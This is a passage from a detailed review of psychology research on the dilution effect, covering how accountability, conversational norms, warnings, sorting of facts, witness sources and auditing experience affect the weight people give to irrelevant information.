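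### How complicated their thoughts were

Tetlock and Boettger attribute the increase to accountable people thinking about the evidence in a more complex way. They measured this by integrative complexity, a score from 1 to 7 for how many viewpoints a piece of writing distinguishes and how far it connects them. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the scale with people's thoughts on capital punishment. A participant who called it barbaric and could not see why anyone disagreed scored 1. One who thought some crimes called for the death penalty, but worried about executing an innocent person, scored 3 for seeing two sides without connecting them. One who explained why victims and criminals see the matter differently, and then supported the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was certain, scored 5. Even scores are for writing that hints at the next level, for example by qualifying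 a statement or admitting uncertainty.

When participants had only useful facts, the complexity of their thoughts about Robert averaged about 1.4 whether or not they expected an interview. When they also had useless facts, the average was 2.1 for those who expected an interview and 1.5 for those who did not. The averages for David were similar, at 2.1 and 1.6. Supporting and opposing facts also made thoughts more complex among participants who expected an interview. Accountability therefore seems to have changed people's thinking only when they had several facts to think about, which was also when it changed their predictions.

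An average of 2.1 is still low on a scale that goes up to 7. At that level, a person hints at a second interpretation without constructing an elaborate theory. The notes quoted earlier show how far some participants went, taking Robert's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality and his tennis as a sign of energy. Tetlock and Boettger call such efforts interpretive overkill and say that they were more likely in the more complex impressions. But the researchers don't count these readings, so we can't tell from the notes how common they were, or how much rarer they were among people whose answers were confidential.

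The statistical evidence for their explanation is mixed. Among the 40 people in each task who read useless facts, those with more complex thoughts made more moderate predictions, with a correlation of −0.46 in both tasks. Among those who read supporting facts, more complex thoughts went with more extreme predictions, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.23. These positive correlations were too weak to be reliable on their own, but they differed reliably from the negative ones. Complex thinkers therefore seem to have given more weight to whatever additional facts they had, whether or not those facts deserved it, rather than just hedging.

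If accountability increased dilution by making people think in more complex ways, it should not be linked to moderate predictions among people whose thoughts are equally complex. Among people who read useless facts, the correlation between accountability and the extremity of predictions was −0.36 for grades and −0.35 for child abuse. Controlling for complexity weakened these correlations to −0.21 and −0.23, so more than half of each remained. In another analysis with the same control, the extra dilution was still statistically significant in the grade task and narrowly missed significance in the child abuse task. Tetlock and Boettger describe the results as "at most moderate support" for their explanation.

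Among the people who answered in confidence, the complexity of their thinking was not reliably related to how extreme their predictions were, and taking it into account did not change the dilution effect. Complex thinking may help explain why accountable people showed more dilution, but it doesn't explain why the others showed any. Their dilution must have another source, such as an assumption that the facts were relevant or the loss of resemblance that Nisbett and his co-authors proposed. Tetlock and Boettger combine the loss of resemblance with their own explanation, suggesting that as accountable participants tried to fit more details into their picture of Robert, he looked less like a typical top student or a typical failing one.

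The complex thoughts also may not have caused the moderate predictions. Participants wrote their thoughts first, so they were not making up reasons for a number they had already given. But a participant who found Robert hard to judge could have written a sketch full of qualifications and then predicted an average grade because of the same doubt. Since qualifications raise the complexity score, complex thoughts and moderate predictions would be correlated even if neither affected the other. One of the two people who scored the thoughts also knew the hypotheses, though this is a smaller concern because the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89.

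### What the participants thought the interviewers wanted

The researchers told participants that they would be interviewed about the types of information people use to form impressions. Participants could reasonably expect to be asked what they had made of each fact, and might want to have an answer ready. The announcement therefore made people answerable for their predictions, but it also drew attention to their use of information and may have implied that using more of it was better. An interview about how accurate the predictions were, or about which facts people had decided to ignore, might have had a different effect. Tetlock and Boettger accept that participants may have thought the experimenter expected them to use all the evidence in preparing for the conversation.

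Tetlock's theory of accountability makes this problem more serious. According to the theory, people engage in preemptive self-criticism when they don't know what their audience thinks, but tend to adopt the audience's opinion when they think they know it. The participants didn't know what the interviewers thought of Robert, but they could easily guess that people who had written a description of him and planned to ask about it considered its contents worth using. On this reading, accountable participants diluted their predictions mainly because they were conforming to what they took to be the researchers' view of the facts, rather than because they had thought carefully about objections.

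The warning that the facts might not be useful should have weakened that impression, but participants diluted their predictions anyway. With such a general warning, participants could ignore some facts but didn't know which ones, and those who expected to be questioned may not have wanted to risk ignoring the wrong ones. Tetlock and Boettger later helped conduct a more direct test, published in 1996, of what happens when people have less reason to assume that the facts matter.

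The instructions may have contributed to the result. The experimenter told participants to predict approximately 3.0 for Robert, or tick the midpoint for David, if they found nothing useful, which made the middle an approved answer. Suppose that 16 of the 20 accountable people who read useless facts about Robert gave up and answered 3.0, and the other four made predictions as far from 3.0, on average, as people who knew only his study hours. The average distance from the middle would be 0.12, almost the same as the 0.11 that Tetlock and Boettger found. It would also be about the same if all 20 had moved most of the way toward 3.0.

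In the first case, most people abandon a good clue, as many participants did in the detective-story experiment when they went back to 50% after a useless clue. In the second, everyone keeps using the clue but gives it much less weight. Tetlock and Boettger published only averages, so we can't tell which happened. But the instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because the accountable people who knew only Robert's study hours were also allowed to answer 3.0 and still made bold predictions.

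### When a fact is too absurd to use

If accountable people dilute because they work hard to find connections, the effect should disappear when there is no connection to find. Tetlock and Boettger therefore expected no dilution from details about methane storms on Jupiter or communal violence in Burundi, but they did not test this.

This prediction is plausible, but confirming it would reveal little about the cause, because the conversational and resemblance explanations both lead to it. Under the resemblance explanation, unrest in Burundi is not a feature of Robert and so cannot make him look less like a typical good student. A more informative test would use absurdly irrelevant facts about Robert himself, such as the number of letters in his dentist's surname. On a strict version of the resemblance account, such a fact should still cause dilution because it is about him, whereas people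 looking for a connection with his grades would find none.

### How firm the result is

Each figure in the table is the average of only 20 people, because Tetlock and Boettger combined the two versions of each description. Accountability increased dilution by a statistically significant amount in both tasks. If it had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance with probabilities of about 0.02 and 0.04. For grades, useless facts moved the accountable group's judgments 0.25 points further toward the middle than they moved the other group's. Working backwards from the published test statistic gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.47. In the child abuse task, the extra shift was 1.2 points, with an interval of about 0.07 to 2.33. The effect of accountability could therefore be very large or too small to matter.

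The same people must have done both tasks, because each task needed 160 people to fill its conditions and only 160 took part. The second task therefore shows that the effect is not limited to grades, but it does not replicate the effect with new participants. Highhouse and colleagues found no dilution in the grade task with 796 people, but they tested the basic effect, not the influence of an expected interview. Their result casts doubt on the 45% reduction among people who answered in confidence, and leaves open whether a larger experiment would reproduce the 82% reduction among those who expected an interview.

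In *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, Ruscio (2000) modelled his accountability instructions on Tetlock's but got a different result. He asked 112 students to predict how antisocial each of 100 men was from the men's scores on a personality test. Everyone saw two scores that were fairly good predictors. Some students also saw two more good ones, and others saw three or six weak ones, such as scores for depression and fears. Half the students expected to justify their strategy to their peers in a taped discussion.

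Ruscio thought accountability might make predictions less accurate by increasing dilution. Students did predict less accurately when they saw weak predictors as well as good ones. The average correlation between their predictions and the men's actual scores for antisocial behaviour was 0.34, compared with 0.42 when they saw only good predictors. But accountability made no difference to accuracy or to the weight students gave each kind of predictor. It made their confidence more appropriate, though only when all the scores they saw were good predictors.

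One likely reason for the difference is that Ruscio told the students which scores were weak and explained that clinics collect them routinely. The students had no need to wonder why the weak scores were included, and a discussion of strategy gives no reason to think that a good strategy uses everything. Even so, of the 53 students who saw weak scores and stayed in the analysis, 19 made predictions that best fitted a rule of weighting all the scores equally. Knowing that information is weak evidently does not stop everyone from using it, but it may keep accountability from making the problem worse.

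The two experiments differ in other ways too. Ruscio's weak scores had some predictive value, so giving them a little weight was not a mistake, and it is harder to make up a story about a test score than about a man's love life. His null result also comes from few people, since only about half of those 53 students expected a discussion. The result suggests that accountability won't increase the use of poor information in every setting, but it does not refute Tetlock and Boettger.

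Later writers have often stated the 1989 finding without these reservations. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) lists it among the perverse effects of accountability, along with putting more money into failing investments. In *The Impact of Nondiagnostic Information on Selection Decision Making*, Dalal, Sassaman and Zhu (2020) warn employers that useless information about job applicants will probably do more harm because the people hiring are accountable for their choices. The worry is reasonable, but it applies a result from undergraduates awaiting one kind of interview to managers who may have to answer for how their new employees perform.

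Dalal and colleagues also say that predictions based on Robert's study hours alone were more accurate than the diluted ones. But Tetlock and Boettger could not measure accuracy, because they invented Robert and he had no real grades. Ruscio, who could compare his students' predictions with real scores, found that moderately diluted predictions were the most accurate, because people's undiluted predictions tend to be too extreme. Accountable participants may have had a poor reason for moving their predictions toward 3.0, but we cannot tell from the 1989 data whether this made the predictions less accurate.

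## What happens when people are told the details may not matter

If people weaken their judgments because they assume that every fact they receive is relevant, they should stop when they no longer have reason to assume this. This prediction follows from Grice's point that a speaker can cancel an implicature. Researchers have tried to remove the assumption by warning participants that some of the information might be irrelevant, having them pick out the useless facts themselves, or presenting the facts as coming from someone other than the experimenter.

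Either result of such an experiment can be explained in more than one way. If dilution persists despite a warning, participants may not have taken the warning seriously, or they may have kept looking for relevance out of habit. If dilution disappears, the warning may have worked for another reason, such as hinting that the experimenter wanted people to ignore certain facts.

### Combining the test with accountability

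Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger (1996), in *The dilution effect: Judgmental bias, conversational convention, or a bit of both?*, varied both accountability and whether the usual norms of conversation applied to the information. The 1989 experiment had varied only accountability. Varying both lets researchers test whether accountable people dilute more because they take the experimenter's choice of facts more seriously, or for a reason unrelated to the experimenter. The table shows the results expected under three views of the relevance assumption.

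| Condition | It causes all dilution | It causes only the increase from accountability | It plays no part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms apply, answers confidential | Dilution | Dilution | Dilution |
| Norms apply, justification expected | More dilution | More dilution | More dilution |
| Norms suspended, answers confidential | None | Dilution | Dilution |
| Norms suspended, justification expected | None | Dilution, but no more than in confidence | More dilution |

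The predictions in the first two rows are the same under all three views, so the 1989 results could not distinguish between the views. In the last row, each view leads to a different prediction, so the most informative group is accountable people who have no reason to expect the details to be relevant.

Manoel's (2010) master's project on how consumers judge products, *The Dilution Effect*, lists Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger among the researchers who think dilution arises only because participants apply conversational norms to experiments that break them. That would favour the first view, although the "bit of both" in their paper's title allows for the second. Manoel does not give the results for the separate combinations, which are needed to decide between the views.

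### A warning before a sales scenario

Igou and Bless ran the test with judgments of a product. Participants read either good or bad information about it. Before the sales scenario began, half of them were told that some of what they were about to read might not be relevant to their task. Among participants who got no warning, useless information made judgments based on good and bad information more alike, as in other dilution experiments. This dilution effect did not appear among those who had been warned.

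This is the most direct evidence for the conversational explanation, and it is surprising that such a vague warning eliminated dilution entirely. Suppose a reader would normally be 90% sure that any given fact matters, and the warning lowers this to 60%. If dilution were proportional to her confidence, the warning would remove only a third of it. To remove all of it, she would have to use her own judgment about which facts are useless and ignore exactly those. She could probably do this, because researchers choose facts that most people already consider uninformative. On this account, people can see that tennis has nothing to do with grades, but they use it out of deference to whoever mentioned it and stop when told that some details may not matter.

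But other warnings have not had this effect. Tetlock and Boettger told everyone that the information might or might not be useful, and still found a lot of dilution. Manoel told 60 people that product information "may or may not be helpful" and asked them to judge four snowboarding products and four body care products. People who knew little about the type of product still showed dilution when the description included concrete irrelevant features, while knowledgeable people did not. Vague irrelevant features could even improve the novices' opinions, as though they had read some benefit into them.

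Neither of these experiments included people who received no warning, so the warnings may have reduced dilution without eliminating it. The wording may also matter, because telling people that some of the information might be irrelevant suggests that there is something to discard, whereas telling them that it may or may not help is noncommittal. Manoel's knowledgeable participants presumably knew what to discard without any help.

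Participants will treat the warning itself as part of the conversation and wonder why the experimenter gave it. They may naturally conclude that she has included some useless facts to see whether people notice. Those who do will ignore the useless facts, whatever would otherwise have made them dilute. For example, the hint could also work on someone who thinks less of a product because the extra details make it look less like a typical good one. Igou and Bless's result therefore shows that people can stop diluting when given a reason to, but it is weaker evidence about why they dilute in the first place.

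### The dispute between Kemmelmeier and Igou

Kemmelmeier similarly denies that conversational norms are the basis of dilution, but accepts that they may help eliminate it. He supports the denial with his reanalysis of Igou and Bless's data, an experiment with 224 people that produced no evidence for the conversational explanation, and a meta-analysis combining the results of the available studies.

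Experiments like Igou and Bless's are hard to interpret statistically. Researchers need to show that the amounts of dilution with and without a warning differ reliably, which takes far more participants than detecting dilution alone. Finding significant dilution only in the group without a warning is not enough, because chance will often put one result above the threshold for statistical significance and another below it. Suppose 100 people, half of them with useless facts and half without, give a good chance of detecting dilution. Researchers would need four groups and about 400 people to have the same chance of detecting that a warning eliminates it, and about 1,600 people to detect that a warning halves it.

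The same arithmetic limits what Kemmelmeier's experiment can show. If he divided 224 people equally among four such groups, he had an 80% chance of detecting the influence of conversational norms only if suspending them reduced dilution by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is a lot in psychology. The experiment alone is reasonable evidence that conversational norms are not the main cause of a large effect, but it could easily have missed a smaller contribution. The meta-analysis is a better basis for his conclusion because it includes more people.

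Both sides could also be right. Kemmelmeier concludes from the meta-analysis that dilution occurs independently of conversational norms, meaning that it doesn't require them. Igou and Bless had claimed only that dilution results "in part" from those norms. Dilution may have several causes, and people's assumption that the details are relevant may add to an effect that would exist without it.

Kemmelmeier prefers a social-perceptual explanation, in which dilution comes from the way people form impressions of others. In his experiment, only people with a high personal need for structure, who like order and dislike ambiguity, showed dilution. They may judge Robert by how well he fits a simple type, such as the hard-working student, so that each irrelevant detail makes him fit less well. This result is harder to explain by conversational norms, since nearly everyone expects speakers to be relevant,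 including people who are comfortable with disorder.

This result is suggestive, but it doesn't exclude the conversational explanation. Kemmelmeier could not assign people a personality, and those with a high need for structure may differ from others in many ways. For example, they may be particularly unwilling to leave a fact unexplained, which would also make them the most likely to look for a reason why the experimenter mentioned it.

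Igou defended the original study in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), arguing that Kemmelmeier's alternative, which he called a motivational explanation, has limitations of its own. Kemmelmeier replied in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened When Nondiagnostic Objections Are Added?* (2007) that the objections had no merit. He conceded, however, that Igou had identified an unanswered question about processing motivation, meaning how much people want to think about the information.

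That question also affects how to understand accountability. In the 1989 study, people who expected an interview had more reason to think hard, and they diluted more. But people with a high need for structure don't obviously think harder, and they might stop sooner because they like clear-cut answers. If both groups are especially prone to dilution, effort alone cannot explain it. Either the two groups dilute for different reasons, or they have something else in common, such as discomfort at leaving a fact out.

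Madsen and colleagues quote a further argument by Kemmelmeier, from outside the laboratory. Dilution also occurs when nobody in particular has supplied the useless information, or when the supplier may be trying to deceive, as in the audits that Waller and Zimbelman studied in 2003. An auditor who suspects a client has little reason to assume that the client is being cooperative. This is a good objection to the idea that people consciously work out why a speaker mentioned something. It is weaker if people look for relevance out of habit, since they could do so without thinking about the speaker.

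### Sorting the facts and removing them

A general warning leaves people to work out which facts are useless. In three experiments with 259 people in total, Kemmelmeier's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2004) found that telling participants to distinguish useful from useless facts did not reduce dilution. Dilution disappeared only when participants removed the useless facts before making their judgments.

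If someone has just classified Robert's tennis as useless for predicting his grades, and their prediction still moves toward the average, a belief that the tennis matters is probably not the cause. Kemmelmeier argues that the details affect how people perceive Robert as long as they are in the description, even when people know the details are irrelevant. Manoel's review describes similar evidence from research on expertise, including work by James Shanteau (1993), in which novices seemed unable to ignore irrelevant information even after recognising it as irrelevant.

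A defender of the conversational explanation could reply that the relevance assumption also concerns the speaker's opinion. Participants might think the detail about tennis is useless but suspect that the experimenter, who presumably knows more about the task, disagrees, and so compromise between the two views. This reply is partly convincing, but an experimenter who asks people to separate useful facts from useless ones has more or less admitted that some are useless.

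The finding about removal is less informative than the finding about sorting. Once the useless facts are gone, participants are in almost the same position as people who never received them, so nearly every explanation predicts little or no dilution. The failure of sorting alone to reduce dilution counts against the conversational explanation, but the three experiments averaged about 86 people each, so any one of them could have missed a moderate reduction.

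These results seem to fit poorly with those of Igou and Bless. A vague warning from the experimenter eliminated dilution, while participants' own judgments about particular facts made no difference. The products and people that participants judged may explain some of the difference, as may chance. It is also possible that people need someone else's authority before they will leave a fact out.

### Whether better conversationalists dilute more

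Researchers can also test the conversational explanation by comparing people who differ in how well they follow the rules of conversation. If dilution comes from applying those rules where they do not hold, people who are especially good at following them should be more prone to it. If dilution were simply a failure to think clearly, we would expect the opposite.

Slugoski and Wilson (1998), in *Contribution of conversation skills to the production of judgmental errors*, measured how much people seek relevance in conversation and how responsive they are to others. They compared these two conversational skills with performance on six judgment tasks, including a dilution task and one on base rates. A combination of the two measures, which they called pragmatic competence, predicted performance on two separate subsets of the tasks. They concluded that biased social judgments come partly from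 what participants expect of a cooperative experimenter, and that only some of these expectations are reasonable.

This approach avoids the problem that a warning can act as a hint, because participants are not told anything unusual. But it compares different people, and those who do well on a test of conversational skill may also read more carefully or take the experiment more seriously, which could lead them to use more of the facts. The division of the tasks into separate subsets also complicates the explanation, because if a single tendency to trust the experimenter lay behind all six biases, they would probably be more strongly correlated.

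### Witnesses instead of an experimenter

Madsen and colleagues tried to remove the experimenter from the conversation by having the facts come from witnesses at a trial. Participants recruited online imagined being jurors in a simplified version of a real case from Paris. A homeless man, Tommy, had died of a brain injury after a fall, and the prosecution accused another man, Siem, of assaulting him. Participants estimated how likely it was that Siem had done it, read one or two further statements and then gave a new estimate.

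The useful statement was that Siem had argued with Tommy about drugs and threatened him several times. The useless one was that Siem took long strides and liked to wear funny, brightly coloured clothes. Half the participants read only the useful statement, and the other half read the useless one after it. In one version of the experiment, named witnesses made the statements, while in the other they were just information added to the initial inquiry. Madsen and colleagues excluded 15 people who finished in less than two minutes and analysed the answers of the other 185. The table gives the average estimates of the chance that Siem was guilty, with group sizes worked out from the published tests.

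| Statements and source | People | First estimate | Final estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful only, no witness | 43 | 60.7% | 69.9% | +9.3 |
| Useful and useless, no witness | 49 | 64.4% | 69.2% | +4.8 |
| Useful only, witness | 46 | 59.0% | 66.3% | +7.4 |
| Useful and useless, witnesses | 47 | 62.7% | 61.3% | −1.4 |

Estimates rose by about 8 points among people who read only the useful statement and by about 2 points among those who also read the irrelevant one, a statistically reliable difference (p = 0.019). Madsen and colleagues infer that conversational norms did not cause the dilution in earlier studies, since dilution also occurred when the facts did not appear to come from the experimenter.

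The evidence for the dilution is weaker than it looks from the p-value. The people who were about to read both statements gave estimates about 3.7 points higher than the others before reading either one. This was presumably chance, but people who start with a higher estimate tend to raise it less. The two groups' final estimates differed by only about 2.9 points on average, which is too little to be reliable. After a rough adjustment for the first estimates, based on the published averages and tests, the dilution is about 5 points, on the border of statistical significance.

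The design also assumes that jurors are less likely than ordinary participants to expect details to be relevant, but the opposite may be true. Lawyers choose which witnesses to call, and many courts exclude irrelevant evidence. A juror who hears about the defendant's clothes therefore has good reason to think somebody considers them important. Participants also knew that someone had shortened the story considerably, so they might have wondered why the details about clothes had been kept.

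The clothes might even have been real evidence. An anonymous informant had told the police that the attacker was a drug addict of Senegalese descent in his fifties, but had apparently not mentioned bright or funny clothes. A careful juror could take that omission as a slight reason to doubt that Siem was the attacker. Madsen and colleagues do not report a pretest like Tetlock and Boettger's, so we can't tell how many people would have seen this connection.

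The choice of witnesses is another problem, because the useful statement always came from Mrs Lanavan, a 55-year-old social worker with a reputation for being trustworthy and caring, and the useless one from Ms Harry, a 26-year-old drug addict with a serious personality disorder. Useless information reduced the change in people's estimates by 8.7 points in the version with witnesses and by 4.4 points in the version without them. Chance could easily explain the difference between these two reductions. But only the larger one is statistically reliable by itself, and it may reflect distrust of Ms Harry rather than the irrelevance of what she said.

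Madsen and colleagues noticed this and ran a second study, in which 100 people estimated how convinced a jury would be by the useful statement alone and by both statements together. When Mrs Lanavan gave the useful statement, participants thought it would leave a jury 71.6% convinced, and that adding Ms Harry's remarks would reduce this to 63.8%. When the witnesses swapped statements, the estimates were 56.1% for the useful statement alone and 58.6% for both, a difference that was not statistically significant. Madsen and colleagues suggest that useless information dilutes judgments when its source is unreliable but not when its source is reliable.

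The swap does not establish this, because it changed the source of both statements. Participants who learned of the threats from Ms Harry gave a lower figure than their first estimate of 64.2%, so she seems to have weakened the case against Siem. Mrs Lanavan's useless remarks then moved the figure about 31% of the way back toward that estimate. In the other group, Ms Harry's useless remarks moved it about 55% of the way back toward a first estimate of 57.4%. Both shifts are in the direction of dilution, and their sizes do not differ reliably. A better test would have had trustworthy witnesses give both statements.

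Participants' comments are more revealing than the averages. Of the 30 people who commented on the version in which Mrs Lanavan gave the useful statement, 11 thought Ms Harry's evidence would make no difference to a jury and 13 thought it would. One of the 13 suggested that the prosecution "loses some credibility" by calling a witness who has nothing substantial to contribute, which is close to the reasoning behind the weak evidence effect.

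A juror who reasons like this weakens her judgment because of what the prosecution's choice of witness implies about the rest of its case, not because she thinks Siem's clothes matter. She is still inferring why someone presented the information, so replacing the experimenter with witnesses may only have given participants a different speaker to think about.

Madsen and colleagues also suggest how the relevance assumption could make judgments less extreme. If people think a detail matters but can't see how, the evidence may seem noisier, and people should revise their beliefs less when evidence is noisy. This would explain why dilution moves high and low predictions toward the middle. But this explanation works only if people treat all the facts as a single body of evidence. Someone who can't tell how Robert's tennis matters has no reason to trust his study hours less, just as a second thermometer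 with an unreadable scale doesn't make the first one less accurate.

### Needing a reason to leave something out

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, raised a more general doubt about these tests in a 2011 online discussion of Igou's *Judgments and decisions based on attempts to disambiguate the given information*. (The website appears to have swapped the names on the two men's comments, since the one attributed to Mercier begins "Dear Hugo".) Mercier distinguished between understanding what someone has said and reasoning about what to do with it. Participants who are told that the experimenter chose some facts at random still have to understand all of them, because some could be useful. He therefore doubted that a disclaimer changes how people understand a useless fact. He thought it gives them a justification for ignoring the fact, and that people normally use such facts because they find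 it hard to justify leaving them out.

Mercier's suggestion connects the research on warnings with the research on accountability. People who expect an interview should be the most troubled by lacking a justification, and they should benefit most from a disclaimer because they can repeat it to the interviewer. The suggestion might also reconcile Igou and Bless's result with Kemmelmeier's sorting experiments. A participant can cite the experimenter's warning as a reason for ignoring a fact, but if she classified the fact as useless herself, she might have to defend that opinion.

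The lack of a justification for ignoring details does not explain every case. Participants in the detective-story experiment by Albertazzi and colleagues had figures showing that some clues were worthless, an excellent justification for ignoring them, yet they still responded to those clues. Some of Ruscio's students likewise gave full weight to test scores that he had told them were weak. Either these people did not recognise a good justification, or they diluted their judgments for another reason.

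Igou agreed that researchers know little about whether conversational inferences are automatic or deliberate, but he found it hard to believe that they are mostly conscious, given how often people make them in everyday life. He also accepted that experiments with explicit disclaimers reveal little about what people do without them. Subtler changes to the conversation are more useful for that, and as an example he cited an experiment he and Bless published in 2003. Participants read one argument for something and one against it, and the second argument had the greater influence only when the same person presented both. Igou doubted that people had stopped to consider why there were one or two speakers, so he took the result as evidence of a mostly automatic process.

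A dilution experiment could use the same method. Participants might hear about Robert's study hours and his tennis from one person, or from two people who each mention one detail without knowing what the other said. If dilution happens because people wonder why a speaker would add the tennis after mentioning the study hours, it should be weaker with two speakers. If it happens because the tennis makes Robert look less like a typical good student, the number of speakers should make no difference. Neither version would include a warning, so participants would have no new excuse for ignoring the tennis.

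## Which kinds of accountability help and which harm

Researchers use "accountability" to describe several different arrangements, which partly explains why their results can look inconsistent. People who expect to justify a judgment may or may not know what their questioner would like to hear. They may learn about the questioning before they see any evidence, or only after making up their minds. They may have to explain how they reached their answer, or they may only have to be right.

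In one form of accountability, people learn before they see the evidence that they will have to justify their judgment to an audience whose views they don't know. Sluga's dissertation, *Hour of Judgment*, traces this arrangement to a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock. Early experiments suggested that it makes people think more carefully, so researchers who test accountability as a cure for a bias have typically used it since. Tetlock and Boettger used it too, so dilution increased under the kind of accountability that looked most likely to help.

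Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, propose a framework for predicting when accountability reduces a bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list examples of accountability succeeding and failing. Accountable people have less inflated opinions of themselves and take evidence against their beliefs more seriously. But they can also be more easily misled by faulty reasoning that sounds plausible, and more reluctant to take risks or choose options with unknown odds.

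These results make sense if accountability makes people both try harder and prefer answers they can defend. Trying harder helps people who would otherwise be careless and who know how to do better, but it does little for people who never learned the necessary method, such as a rule of probability. Avoiding a risk is often easy to defend even when taking it would be wiser. Either trying harder or preferring defensible answers could make dilution worse.

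### What people know about their audience

Tetlock and colleagues asked people about capital punishment and other political issues. Their experiment shows that the audience matters a lot, and so does whether people have already taken a stand. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before stating their opinions, and others did so afterwards. The table gives the average integrative complexity of their thoughts, on the scale from 1 to 7, and the average opinion of those who wrote their thoughts first, where 7 is the most liberal.

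| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

Expecting to discuss their opinions with an audience whose views they didn't know made people think in more complex ways only if they wrote down their thoughts before taking a stand. Among people who took a stand first, those who expected a discussion had simpler thoughts than those who answered in confidence, probably because they were collecting reasons why they were right. Everyone who expected a discussion knew about it before giving an opinion, so the difference came from committing to a position first, not from learning late that they would have to defend it.

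People who expected to talk to a liberal or a conservative shifted their opinions toward that person's views, but again only if they had written down their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that participants had tried to see the issues as their audience would, and had come to share part of that view. The researchers had previously thought this kind of agreement might be almost automatic.

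Commitment might protect people from dilution. Suppose someone publicly predicts Robert's grades from his study hours and only then reads about his tennis. If she has to justify her prediction, she has a motive to dismiss the tennis as irrelevant. But she would have the same motive to dismiss real evidence, such as Robert's boredom with his courses.

The effect of accountability can also depend on when people learn about it, as it did in Tetlock and Kim's study of personality predictions. Sluga describes the same pattern in Tetlock's experiment on first impressions, where accountability helped only if people knew about it before they began to weigh the evidence.

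At work, people often know exactly what their audience wants. Managers who have to justify performance ratings to the employees they are rating often give higher ones. Sluga suggests adding a second audience with different wishes, such as a committee that compares several managers' ratings. Leniency raises everyone's ratings, whereas dilution makes the ratings of good and poor workers too similar. The average rating may reveal leniency, but it can stay the same when managers dilute, because lower ratings for good workers offset higher ratings for poor ones.

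### Auditors and irrelevant evidence

Auditors, who check whether companies' accounts are accurate, are useful to test because they weigh evidence for a living and answer to superiors. Hackenbrack (1992), in *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment*, asked auditors how much a fictitious company's exposure to fraud had changed. They reported smaller changes when relevant evidence was mixed with documents that had no bearing on fraud than when they rated the relevant evidence separately.

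Perry (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments*, reports that when the relevant evidence pointed toward fraud, irrelevant papers that put the company in a good or a bad light caused more dilution than neutral ones. Even unflattering papers made auditors less suspicious, perhaps because the auditors were comparing the company with their idea of a typical fraudulent firm, and any noticeable feature outside that idea makes the match worse. When the relevant evidence pointed away from fraud, however, the tone of the papers made no difference, according to Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*.

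Two experiments published in 1997 varied accountability, which Hackenbrack had not done. In *Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments*, Hoffman and Patton (1997) had auditors estimate the likelihood of fraud in six cases. Some expected their answers to remain anonymous, while others learned that they might have to defend theirs before a panel of experienced auditors. Irrelevant details diluted the judgments of both groups, and the effect was no larger in the accountable group. The accountable auditors did, however, rate fraud as more likely.

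Accountability can make auditors more suspicious without reducing the effect of irrelevant details. Suppose an anonymous auditor puts the chance of fraud at 60% from the relevant evidence alone, and at 50% when the case also contains irrelevant details. If an accountable auditor answers 70% and 60%, both her estimates are higher, but the irrelevant details still lower her answer by 10 points. An auditor who misses a fraud can expose her firm to lawsuits and heavy losses, so experienced colleagues will presumably forgive a false alarm more readily. In terms of Tetlock's theory, these auditors may have been adopting the view they expected their audience to hold.

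In the other experiment, reported in *The influence of time pressure and accountability on auditors' processing*, Glover (1997) predicted that accountability would increase dilution and time pressure would reduce it. Auditors first read eight short cases and judged how likely each company was to have misstated the amount its customers owed. They then judged a longer case that combined the relevant facts from one of the short cases with irrelevant ones. The irrelevant facts made their judgments less extreme, and accountability did not significantly change this effect, with or without time pressure. Time pressure reduced the dilution but did not eliminate it, according to Wood's summary in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*.

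Glover thought that auditors who are short of time filter out irrelevant details. This fits Tetlock and Boettger's view that such details dilute people's judgments more when they work harder to use all the facts. But hurried auditors may also miss important details. Perry describes several experiments in which time pressure made auditors less effective. In another, auditors under time pressure did their main task as well as before but were worse at a secondary task, noticing signs of possible fraud.

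Neither of the 1997 experiments found the increase in dilution that Tetlock and Boettger had found among undergraduates. A statistically nonsignificant result does not rule out an increase, but there are reasons to expect a smaller one among auditors. They are used to having superiors review their work, so they may feel accountable even when promised anonymity. Hoffman and Patton's accountable group also knew only that they might have to defend their answers, whereas the undergraduates expected to be interviewed. And the undergraduates expected questions about the types of information people use, while a panel of auditors presumably cares more about whether the company is committing fraud.

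Eilifsen and colleagues also point out that auditors constantly have to separate relevant from irrelevant evidence, so the conversational norms that psychologists have studied may not apply to what they read. If so, the 1997 results fit the view that the relevance assumption causes only the increase in dilution under accountability, not dilution itself. This evidence is suggestive at best, because researchers still wrote the cases and chose what to include, and the auditors knew it.

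In an experiment reported in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006) found that accountability affected both how often internal auditors diluted their judgments and by how much. The level of the organisation to which the auditors reported made no significant difference. The researchers do not say in their summary of the results whether accountability increased or reduced dilution, so the results do not necessarily support the 1989 finding.

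Experience may offer better protection. In *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence*, Shelton (1999) asked auditors to judge whether a company was likely to stay in business. Irrelevant information diluted the judgments of audit seniors, who are fairly junior despite their title, but not those of managers and partners. Shelton did not test accountability, and the comparison cannot show that experience itself made the difference, because auditors who are good at ignoring irrelevant details may be more likely to be promoted.

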